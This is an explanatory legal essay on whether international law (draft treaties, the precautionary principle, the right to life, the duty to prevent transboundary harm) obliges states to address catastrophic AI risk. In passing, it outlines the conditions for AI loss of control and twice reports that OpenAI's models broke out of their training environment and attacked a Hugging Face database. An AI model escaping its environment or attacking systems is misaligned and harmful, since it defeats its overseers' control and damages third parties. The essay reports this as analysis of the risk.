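# International law and catastrophic AI risk: proposed treaties, model institutions and intergenerational equity

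## What catastrophic AI risk is and how international law is made

International law is the rules that states accept as binding in dealing with one another. For more than a decade, a small number of lawyers and policy researchers have asked whether it could lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Some argue that existing law already obliges states to act. Others have drafted treaties or designed international bodies that would inspect, license or build the most capable systems. A few base part of their case on intergenerational equity, the principle that each generation holds the world in trust and owes later generations fair treatment.

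### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of societies. The threshold is imprecise, but Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, repeats a rule of thumb that an event killing 10 million people qualifies and one killing 10,000 does not. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

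The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters for law because lawmakers usually learn from accidents. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, for example, states adopted a convention on safety at sea in 1914. Survivors of a catastrophe could still improve the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to do so or to claim compensation, so any useful rule has to be made beforehand.

Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists have no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams. Other experts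 find extinction implausible, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. They expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. All of these are judgements rather than measurements, and a legal argument that needed an agreed probability would fail.

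Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by at least three routes. The most familiar is misuse, in which an AI system lets someone who intends harm do far more of it. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the usual examples. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests did not establish that they would.

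Loss of control does not require a malicious person. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or never. Three conditions would have to coincide: the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause such a scenario. According to Common Dreams, it emerged in July that OpenAI's models had broken out of their training environment and, together with other AI agents, attacked a database of the technology firm Hugging Face over several days before anyone noticed. The incident bears on all three conditions, though it was not a loss of control in the strict sense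 because people could readily regain control.

The remaining route is conflict between states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in December 2024 that an AI arms race is fertile ground for misunderstanding and miscalculation, and he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming (United Nations, *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*). In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, Castel and Castel (2016) warn that several states might try to build rival forms of superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) at the same time, and that the contest itself could lead to war.

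### Why one state's rules cannot remove the risk

A state that regulates its own AI companies strictly is still exposed to risks from companies elsewhere, because an engineered virus or a self-copying program can spread across borders. In a 2021 abstract reprinted in the blog post *AI Regulation* (2023), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman adds that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. Developers can also move abroad. Wilson recalls Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

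Wilson expected that, without a global treaty, countries would put speed before safeguards for fear of falling behind, and that some would refuse to burden their own industry while rivals went unregulated. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, describes the same problem among companies, where even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a competitor could get ahead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give a more practical reason for cooperation in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of recent proposals. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so no state can easily check on its own whether others are keeping to a limit. National law is still needed, because international rules on companies mostly take effect through it.

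### Where international law comes from

There is no world legislature. Under Article 38 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applies treaties, custom and general principles of law. It uses court judgments and scholars' writings to help determine what that law is.

Treaties are written agreements between states. Customary international law has no founding text, and its rules bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. A practice that states regard only as courtesy does not count. A customary rule binds every state, including new ones, although on the usual view a state is exempt if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. States have hardly had time to develop a common practice on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, so any argument from custom has to extend an older, more general rule, such as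 the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. Extending a rule in this way is legitimate. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* points out that most international rules are not specific to any technology, and that the International Court of Justice has applied the law of armed conflict to weapons of every kind.

General principles of law, which Article 38 describes as "recognized by civilized nations", are harder to define. Good faith is a standard example. Lawyers usually look for principles that national legal systems share, though some also accept principles that developed within international law itself. Druzin and colleagues include the precautionary principle, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, it binds even states that have never signed an agreement on AI.

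Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and principles that states adopt without being legally bound, and it is not on the Article 38 list. Most of what governments have so far agreed about AI is soft law, including the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of 2021. Soft law can become binding when negotiators copy it into a treaty or when states begin to treat it as obligatory. Political appeals have even less effect. The calls to rein in the superintelligence race that leaders made at the UN in September 2026, which Aguirre (2026) discusses in *Statement*, created no obligations.

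### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first settle a text and adopt it. A state then signs, which for most treaties shows that it intends to join but does not yet oblige it to carry out the treaty. While its decision is pending, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 bars it from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, normally after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. North Macedonia, for instance, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2026 and still had to complete a legal analysis before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying.

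A treaty that a state has ratified may not yet be in force. The treaty's text sets the condition for entry into force, typically a minimum number of ratifications, and negotiators can set that condition too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and two of them, the United States and China, signed it in 1996 but never ratified it.

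A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because states are equal in law and none can legislate for another. Castel and Castel give the example of the Statute of the International Criminal Court, which does not bind the United States, China or Russia as parties because none of them has ratified it. Any government that hosts frontier AI developers can likewise keep its own duties unchanged by staying out of an AI treaty.

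A state can sometimes be bound by a rule it did not specifically accept. A treaty's content can become customary law, which can bind states that never joined the treaty. States can also consent in advance to decisions they may later dislike. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind the minority too. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, because every member accepted that power when it joined, but each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

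### From the first proposals to the draft treaties

Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered AI the least pressing of three dangers. He thought bioengineering already posed a catastrophic risk and that nanotechnology and AI would do so later. He argued that no existing treaty controls these technologies adequately and that a convention based on precaution could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He wanted one treaty to cover all three because the technologies were likely to merge and because states would otherwise have to negotiate again for each new danger.

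Wilson's model treaty centres on a body of experts with regulatory powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. When the evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern", the experts could require permits, order safety measures or ban a technology, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before carrying on. Where nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, states would still have to guard against the worst case if the cost was modest. His example was a mandatory failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons. The parties could overrule the experts by vote.

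He also wanted special courts, with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in mind. Opponents who feared it would create a black hole had gone to several courts but failed to get meaningful review. Ordinary rules of evidence favour claims that scientists can test, and they cannot run an experiment to find out whether something would end the world.

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) presented the idea of such a treaty to a wider public. The idea's weak point is that states would have to give an outside body authority over their laboratories, which few have ever done. Wilson admitted that states would be unlikely to accept widespread regulation of entirely speculative risks.

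Castel and Castel, writing three years later about superintelligence alone, doubted that a ban would work. They argued that blocking research had always been futile and that the United States, China and Russia would want the economic advantage. They proposed that all UN members develop the technology together, as groups of states had done with the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. Superintelligence would be the "common heritage of mankind", a status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed. No state or company could appropriate it, and those that used it would need a licence from an international authority. They also wanted programmers to write human rights treaties and general principles of law into the machines. But joint development needs the consent of the same powers they expected to reject a ban, and they concede that agreement outside allied groups can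 be difficult.

They also worried about enforcement, remarking that practically any engineer with a personal computer could secretly do the work that a ban on autonomous weapons would forbid. Later drafters could address this problem for the largest AI models, because training one takes a great deal of specialised hardware. Drafters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, as a first filter for danger. They do so because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because the hardware is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors may be able to find and count it.

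After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, catastrophic AI risk went from a specialist subject to a diplomatic one. In July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, where Secretary-General Guterres spoke of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" and backed a new UN body, as CNN reported in *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). Draft treaties began to appear the same year. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which would cap training compute worldwide. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above one compute threshold and would prohibit all models above a higher one. Later proposals include a framework convention, which would set general duties and a procedure for adding detailed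 rules, and Scholefield and colleagues' own plan for audits with a power to pause development. Most of these drafts use a numerical trigger, whereas Wilson's relied on the judgement of a panel.

Some doubt that a new treaty is the best place to start. Just Security warns that treaties take years and much political will, that the technology may develop too quickly for them to keep up, and that negotiators seeking consensus may weaken standards that already apply.

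### The law in December 2026

No treaty in force is aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Older agreements cover parts of the danger. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids biological weapons whether or not AI helped design them. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues find nothing in it that specifically addresses extinction. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He called for the framework to be "principles-based" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*), so even if states agree on one, it might be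 soft law rather than a treaty.

The talks on autonomous weapons, the closest comparable process, give some idea of the pace of treaty-making. Castel and Castel recount that in 2013 the parties to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons decided to convene experts on the subject. In 2023 Guterres wanted a binding ban on fully automated weapons by 2026. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still asking states to open negotiations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

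## Precaution and the right to life: must states already regulate?

Treaty talks are slow, so it matters whether states already have a duty to act. Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that they do. In a 2025 article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, they contend that existing law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

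1. Advanced AI threatens serious or irreversible harm, even though scientists disagree about how likely that harm is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment.
3. The principle obliges states to act against such threats and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life includes a positive duty to protect people, and that duty covers threats that are grave but uncertain.

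If all four hold, every state must regulate AI now. The article uses precaution to determine what the right to life requires, but the right to life might be enough on its own. If it already requires states to act on uncertain threats, the argument doesn't need precaution to be a general principle of law. That would strengthen the argument, because the claims about precaution are easier to attack.

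### How serious a threat has to be

The precautionary principle emerged in environmental law in the 1980s, as governments realised that scientists often confirm a danger only after the damage has happened. States adopted its most influential wording at a UN conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It reads: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI among the dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They cite the number of leading AI experts who are worried about the threat as evidence that it is serious enough. Opponents reply that experts' worry is not evidence of a threat. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a 2024 California bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".

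The legal standard is well below proof. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea asked only for "plausible indications of potential risks". AI probably meets that standard. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN information page. Governments will find a warning from that panel harder to dismiss than an open letter. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous if the harm cannot be undone. Small island states made this point in the 1991 climate negotiations, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

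### Precaution beyond the environment

Principle 15 is about environmental degradation, and an AI takeover is at most partly an environmental problem. Druzin and colleagues therefore have to show that precaution applies beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology that apply it to human health, and to the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, which lets a member restrict a product provisionally while the evidence is insufficient. A European Union court has extended precaution to health and consumer safety. They also argue that because the states at Rio put human beings at the centre of their concerns, a principle meant to protect people from the side effects of their own activities should cover AI too.

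Several authorities doubt that the precautionary principle binds states outside environmental law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar of the principle, wrote in 2007 that its reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". In *Hormones* (1998), a dispute over a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body remarked that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In *EC Biotech* (2006), which concerned European delays in approving genetically modified crops, a WTO panel noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law on any subject.

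The Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since been more receptive to precaution. In a 2011 opinion, it identified "a trend towards" making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In a 2024 opinion on climate change, it advised that states must apply the approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases and that "scientific certainty is not required". But a trend does not establish that the approach is already customary law. Both opinions also concern the law of the sea, so they give little support for applying precaution to a danger unrelated to the environment.

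Druzin and colleagues cite Trouwborst and the sceptical WTO passages in footnotes but do not answer them. Much of their own support shows only that precaution is a general principle of international *environmental* law, or that particular treaties extend it to health. Their claim requires a general principle in the sense of Article 38, which would bind every state on every subject. National legal systems could supply evidence of such a principle, but the article does little more than mention the United States and the EU. A court could still extend the principle by analogy, but on present authority their claim is a better description of how the law might develop than of current law.

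In a September 2026 column in El Espectador, a law professor at the Javeriana University in Colombia is more cautious. The professor treats Principle 15 as a lesson that environmental law learned decades ago, and describes customary law on AI as still forming, since much of the material is soft law and US opposition keeps state practice far from uniform.

### A duty to act or only a permission

Even a well-established precautionary principle might only allow states to regulate, not require them to. Principle 15 uses the mandatory word "shall", as Druzin and colleagues stress, but it rules out only scientific doubt as an excuse for delay. A government that delays to stay ahead of a rival is not using that excuse. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which the columnist in El Espectador attributes to competitive pressure, not scientific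 doubt. Those rules are not about extinction, but a government could give the same reason for postponing rules that are.

On the weakest reading, precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. A state that restricted foreign AI models could still invoke precaution if another state brought a trade complaint. In *Hormones*, the Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from respected sources. But it also held that precaution does not by itself override the normal reading of a trade agreement. The EU lost the case because its ban did not rest on the kind of risk assessment that the agreement requires.

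On the strongest reading, precaution reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to carry on a hazardous activity must first show that it is safe. The UN General Assembly took this position in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, a soft-law text. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that it lacks enough international support. They still recommend it for AI because developers hold most of the relevant information. In their view, no state should allow an AI product onto the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Taken literally, that would bar every frontier model, since nobody fully understands any of them.

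### Sunstein's objection and the role of costs

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made an influential argument against strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every course of action carries some risk, he argued, so a principle against taking risks forbids regulation, inaction and "every step in between". The same argument applies to AI. Unrestricted development might end in catastrophe, but restrictions might delay a cure for a disease or give a hostile state the lead, so a government that had to avoid every serious but uncertain harm could neither restrict AI nor leave it unrestricted.

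Opponents of AI regulation have used this argument. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. When a disaster is possible but nobody can assign it a probability, he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" with "a large margin of safety".

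They therefore give costs a limited role. They take "cost-effective" measures in Principle 15 to mean that a state should choose the least expensive way to achieve the protection it needs. In their view, a state may not weigh the benefits of AI against the chance of extinction and decide to do nothing.

This is a good reply to McGinnis's use of Sunstein, but it does not fully answer the objection. Restricting AI could itself lead to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that a better system would have stopped, and then the exception supports both sides. The right to life also supports both sides. Druzin and colleagues themselves note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect life and contain disease outbreaks. Cost-effectiveness also doesn't determine how much protection a government should aim for, since a licensing office and a worldwide halt to training could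 each be the most cost-effective way to reach a different level of safety.

### The right to life

The reading of precaution with the strongest legal authority makes it part of due diligence, the standard of care a state must meet in preventing harm by those under its control. This reading does more than permit states to act, but it does not reverse the burden of proof. The clearest example is the 2011 opinion on seabed mining, which says that states sponsoring mining companies must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage, and that a state fails in this duty if it disregards plausible risks. Similarly, in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights drew on precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess an industrial hazard and inform the public.

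In both instances the duty came from a treaty, and precaution only raised the level of care required. For AI, the duty has to come from some other rule. The customary duty to prevent harm across borders is one candidate, but Druzin and colleagues base it on the right to life.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the right to life, forbids states to take life arbitrarily. This prohibition covers only what a state's own agents do, but states also have a positive duty to protect people's lives from others. That duty matters for AI because private companies build most frontier systems, and human rights law does not bind them directly. States can fulfil the duty by regulating these companies. The threat does not have to come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so Druzin and colleagues reason that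 it would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control.

The harder question is how certain a threat must be before a state must act. In cases about protecting particular people from attack, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life" of that person. Few governments would accept that extinction by AI meets this test. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, uses a looser test. In General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life, it calls for due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and adds that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also endorses a precautionary approach to environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. That passage does not mention AI, and general comments are not binding, although courts give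 them weight.

The decided cases go less far than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, to show that a threat to life 10 to 15 years away can count. The UN Human Rights Committee did consider that threat, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had that time to act. Druzin and colleagues also rely on European judgments about a rubbish tip in Turkey and a reservoir in Russia, but both cases came to court after an accident. At the Turkish tip, experts had warned of a methane explosion about two years before it happened. Nobody disputes that methane can explode, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all.

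Much therefore depends on whether the threat is "reasonably foreseeable", which is easier to argue in December 2026 than when the article appeared. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models came to light in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly supported him, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Governments can hardly claim they had no warning. Still, a foreseeable event may be very unlikely, and the Committee has not specified how likely a threat must be before the duty applies.

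### People in other countries

Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside the state where the developer is based. Under Article 2 of the Covenant, each party owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as excluding people abroad. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and takes the view in General Comment 36 that a state must regulate companies on its territory when their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle clearly applies to any threat to life, including AI.

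The right to life does not clearly require states to regulate catastrophic AI risk already. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people in Portugal had sued Portugal and 32 other states over greenhouse gas emissions. The court refused to hold that the other states owed them duties under the European Convention, partly because doing so would make a state answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. A claim about AI developed abroad would face the same objection.

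The objection is weaker for larger catastrophes. Extinction would kill the host state's own population, to whom the state undoubtedly owes the duty. The objection matters more for a smaller disaster, such as an engineered epidemic that the host state contains at home but poorer countries do not.

Enforcement is a separate weakness. Druzin and colleagues say one advantage of human rights law is that bodies already exist to hear complaints, as climate campaigners have found. But China has never ratified the Covenant, and neither China nor the United States has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. The right to life is also customary law, so it binds both countries. It is much less clear how much of the broad positive duty the Committee describes has also become customary.

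### Vöneky's argument and Türk's letter

Silja Vöneky, a legal scholar in Freiburg, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. She told Sonntagsblatt, a German church newspaper, that states must protect the right to life as well as refrain from violating it. She argues that they therefore have a duty to examine massive risks and reduce them by regulation, even when the probability is low or unclear. Her argument avoids the dispute over whether precaution applies beyond the environment, but the questions about foreseeability and people abroad remain. Vöneky also wants states to negotiate a treaty, and she thinks lawyers could draft a fairly watertight one if governments had the political will.

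Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is the most prominent official to speak of an obligation. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. A week later he wrote in an open letter to states and AI developers that the few states hosting leading frontier companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and hold them accountable, as quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

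Türk's office is influential, but he cannot bind states, and an "obligation" can be moral as well as legal. The same day, according to El Espectador, President Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. If the United States, home to many of the leading developers, rejected such an obligation, that would count against any new customary rule on AI.

### What a state would have to do

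Druzin and colleagues derive the content of the duty mainly from European judgments on dangerous activities. A state must keep assessing the risk and must have laws that effectively deter threats to life. Those laws should govern how the activity is licensed, operated, secured and supervised, and must compel the people in charge to take practical safety measures. After a deadly incident, the state would have to investigate, prosecute those at fault and compensate victims. A developer who went ahead despite a grave risk could not plead that the system was too complex to predict. States would also have to cooperate. In a 2001 case about a British nuclear fuel plant, the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks.

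Türk's list is more specific to AI. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he asked states to provide for independent verification of what AI agents can do, with access to models, documentation and test environments. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and an independent body could investigate at once. He also wants companies to be required to carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking for and reducing harm to people's rights. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*, this was already the central idea of his office's June 2026 report on states' obligations. As a precaution, he asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until research has made it safe.

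A state might choose other means, such as requiring a deposit. In 2022, Vöneky and the financial mathematician Thorsten Schmidt proposed that companies pay into a fund before releasing a frontier model, as she explained to Sonntagsblatt. A commission of experts would set the amount, and the company would get it back after five or ten years if the risks had not materialised. Human rights courts usually leave such choices to governments, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately do not say what form regulation should take.

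If the argument is right, a state that hosts frontier developers and relies entirely on their promises would clearly be in breach. A harder case is a state that requires licences, outside testing and incident reports, then licenses a training run that its own experts give a 1% chance of ending in permanent loss of control. That state has assessed the risk and supervised the company. Druzin and colleagues name no level of risk at which it must refuse the licence, and neither General Comment 36 nor Principle 15 contains one. Reversing the burden of proof would decide the case against the developer, but that version of precaution has the least support in law.

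## The duty to prevent harm across borders, and responsibility after it

The right to life gives people uncertain protection against AI developed in another country. Customary international law has an older rule, the duty of prevention. A state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to other states. The duty binds states that have joined no AI treaty, but courts have developed it mainly in disputes about the environment.

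Prevention applies to foreseeable risks, such as a leak from a chemical plant beside a border river, while precaution applies to uncertain ones, where scientists still disagree about whether the danger exists. The two overlap because foreseeability covers more than what officials know. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary by a UN body of legal experts, a state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but it must keep looking for activities that carry a risk. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government can't make a danger unforeseeable by declining to investigate it.

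### Three disputes that shaped the duty

The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures a neighbour by fumes, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Although a private company ran the smelter, the tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the company complied.

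In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. Every state, the Court said, has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. This is the best precedent for extending the duty of prevention to AI, since it is not limited to environmental damage. Its weakness is that the obligation covers only acts the state knows about.

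In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court confirmed that prevention is a customary duty and that it requires due diligence, which includes enforcing the rules as well as passing them. It added that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that could cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to notify and consult Argentina, but Argentina did not prove unlawful pollution. The Court's only remedy for the failure to notify was to declare that Uruguay had been in breach.

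### The 2001 articles

The Commission's articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), turn the duty into a procedure. A state must require prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, including activities already under way, and must base its decision on a risk assessment. If the assessment shows such a risk, the state must send the assessment to the countries likely to be harmed and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Those countries can demand consultations but have no veto. The host state may withhold trade secrets and information vital to national security, but must still share as much as it can.

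The International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm are not treaty obligations. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered them through the Commission, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely took note of them. An article binds a state only if it reflects customary international law. The general duty in Article 3 clearly does, but it is much more doubtful that the six-month wait does.

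Whether the articles would cover frontier AI depends on two definitions. One is the definition of risk, which includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a state would not need to show that an AI catastrophe was likely.

The other definition is an obstacle because the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. In its commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, an accidental explosion would be a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but their use in a war would not, because somebody has to decide to use them. By analogy, it would be hard to apply the articles to harm from a pathogen that a terrorist designed with an AI model. A model that escaped control and shut down a foreign power grid would be closer to the explosion,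 although it would act through data. Copying confidential files would probably fall outside the articles. However, customary law may be broader than the articles, and Article 18 leaves other customary rules untouched.

### The climate opinion of 2025

The International Court of Justice gave the fullest judicial account of prevention in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (23 July 2025). The General Assembly had asked in March 2023 what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions and what follows if they fail. The request began as a student campaign that Vanuatu and other states took up, according to Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025). Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one is unusually persuasive because every judge voted for it, which had happened with only four of the Court's earlier opinions.

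The Court held that the duty of prevention covers a global problem like climate change, rejecting an argument made by several states, including the Nordic countries. In 1996 it had already recognised a duty to respect the environment beyond any state's control, so the duty of prevention could not apply only between neighbouring states.

The Court treats prevention as a duty of conduct. A state must do what is reasonably within its power to prevent harm, and it does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. Its obligations include regulating private companies, enforcing the regulations, assessing risks and seeking the scientific information needed to judge them. The Court follows the 2011 opinion on seabed mining in making precaution part of due diligence. Sometimes a state must also notify and consult other states. The standard is higher for more capable states, and it rises with the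 probability and seriousness of the harm.

### What carries over from emissions to AI

Much of this would apply to AI unchanged. If more serious potential harm raises the standard of diligence, even a modest chance of catastrophe demands a lot of care from a country as capable as the United States or China. The Court also accepts that non-binding standards can help determine what diligence requires. Soft law on AI could therefore have some legal effect without becoming a treaty, since a court could ask why a state had ignored it.

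The strictest part of the opinion applies less well to AI. The Court called the standard of diligence for the climate "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established", and it could rely on decades of reports from the UN's climate scientists. The UN's panel on AI has warned of catastrophic harm, but experts do not agree on how likely it is. The opinion is also about environmental harm throughout. A lawyer could still make a respectable argument, though only by analogy, because the Court itself traces the duty back to *Corfu Channel*, where the hazard was a minefield.

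Responsibility is in some ways easier to assign for AI disasters than for climate change. Every state emits greenhouse gases, so each could say that its share was too small to matter, whereas only a few states host frontier AI developers. Investigators might also trace a disaster to one company's model, although they might fail if the system had copied itself widely or if the harm came from a pathogen of unknown origin.

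The opinion says that states also have a duty to cooperate on the climate. They must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. An equivalent duty for AI would make a flat refusal to discuss the problem harder to defend, but it would not oblige the United States or China to accept any particular draft treaty.

Legal scholars have tried to close a similar gap for cyberattacks. The Oxford Process, a group that includes Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 specialists have signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI too, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh and Walton (September 2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*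 that technology leaders' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The statements and the article cannot create a customary rule by themselves.

### How a state becomes responsible

When a state breaks an international duty, the law of state responsibility determines the consequences. The International Law Commission set out these rules in a separate set of articles in 2001, and the International Court of Justice treats many of them as customary international law.

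A claimant must first attribute an act or omission to the state. The conduct of a government department counts as the state's own, but a private company's conduct normally does not. However, the Court explained in the climate opinion that if a government fails to regulate a company with due diligence, that failure is the government's own omission, so the claimant doesn't need to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

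The claimant must then prove that the state breached its duty of prevention by not taking measures within its power. Weak domestic law is not a defence. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed against Britain because a British shipyard had built a warship for the Confederacy. According to the Commission's commentary, the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A tribunal could likewise reject a government's defence that it had never passed an AI law.

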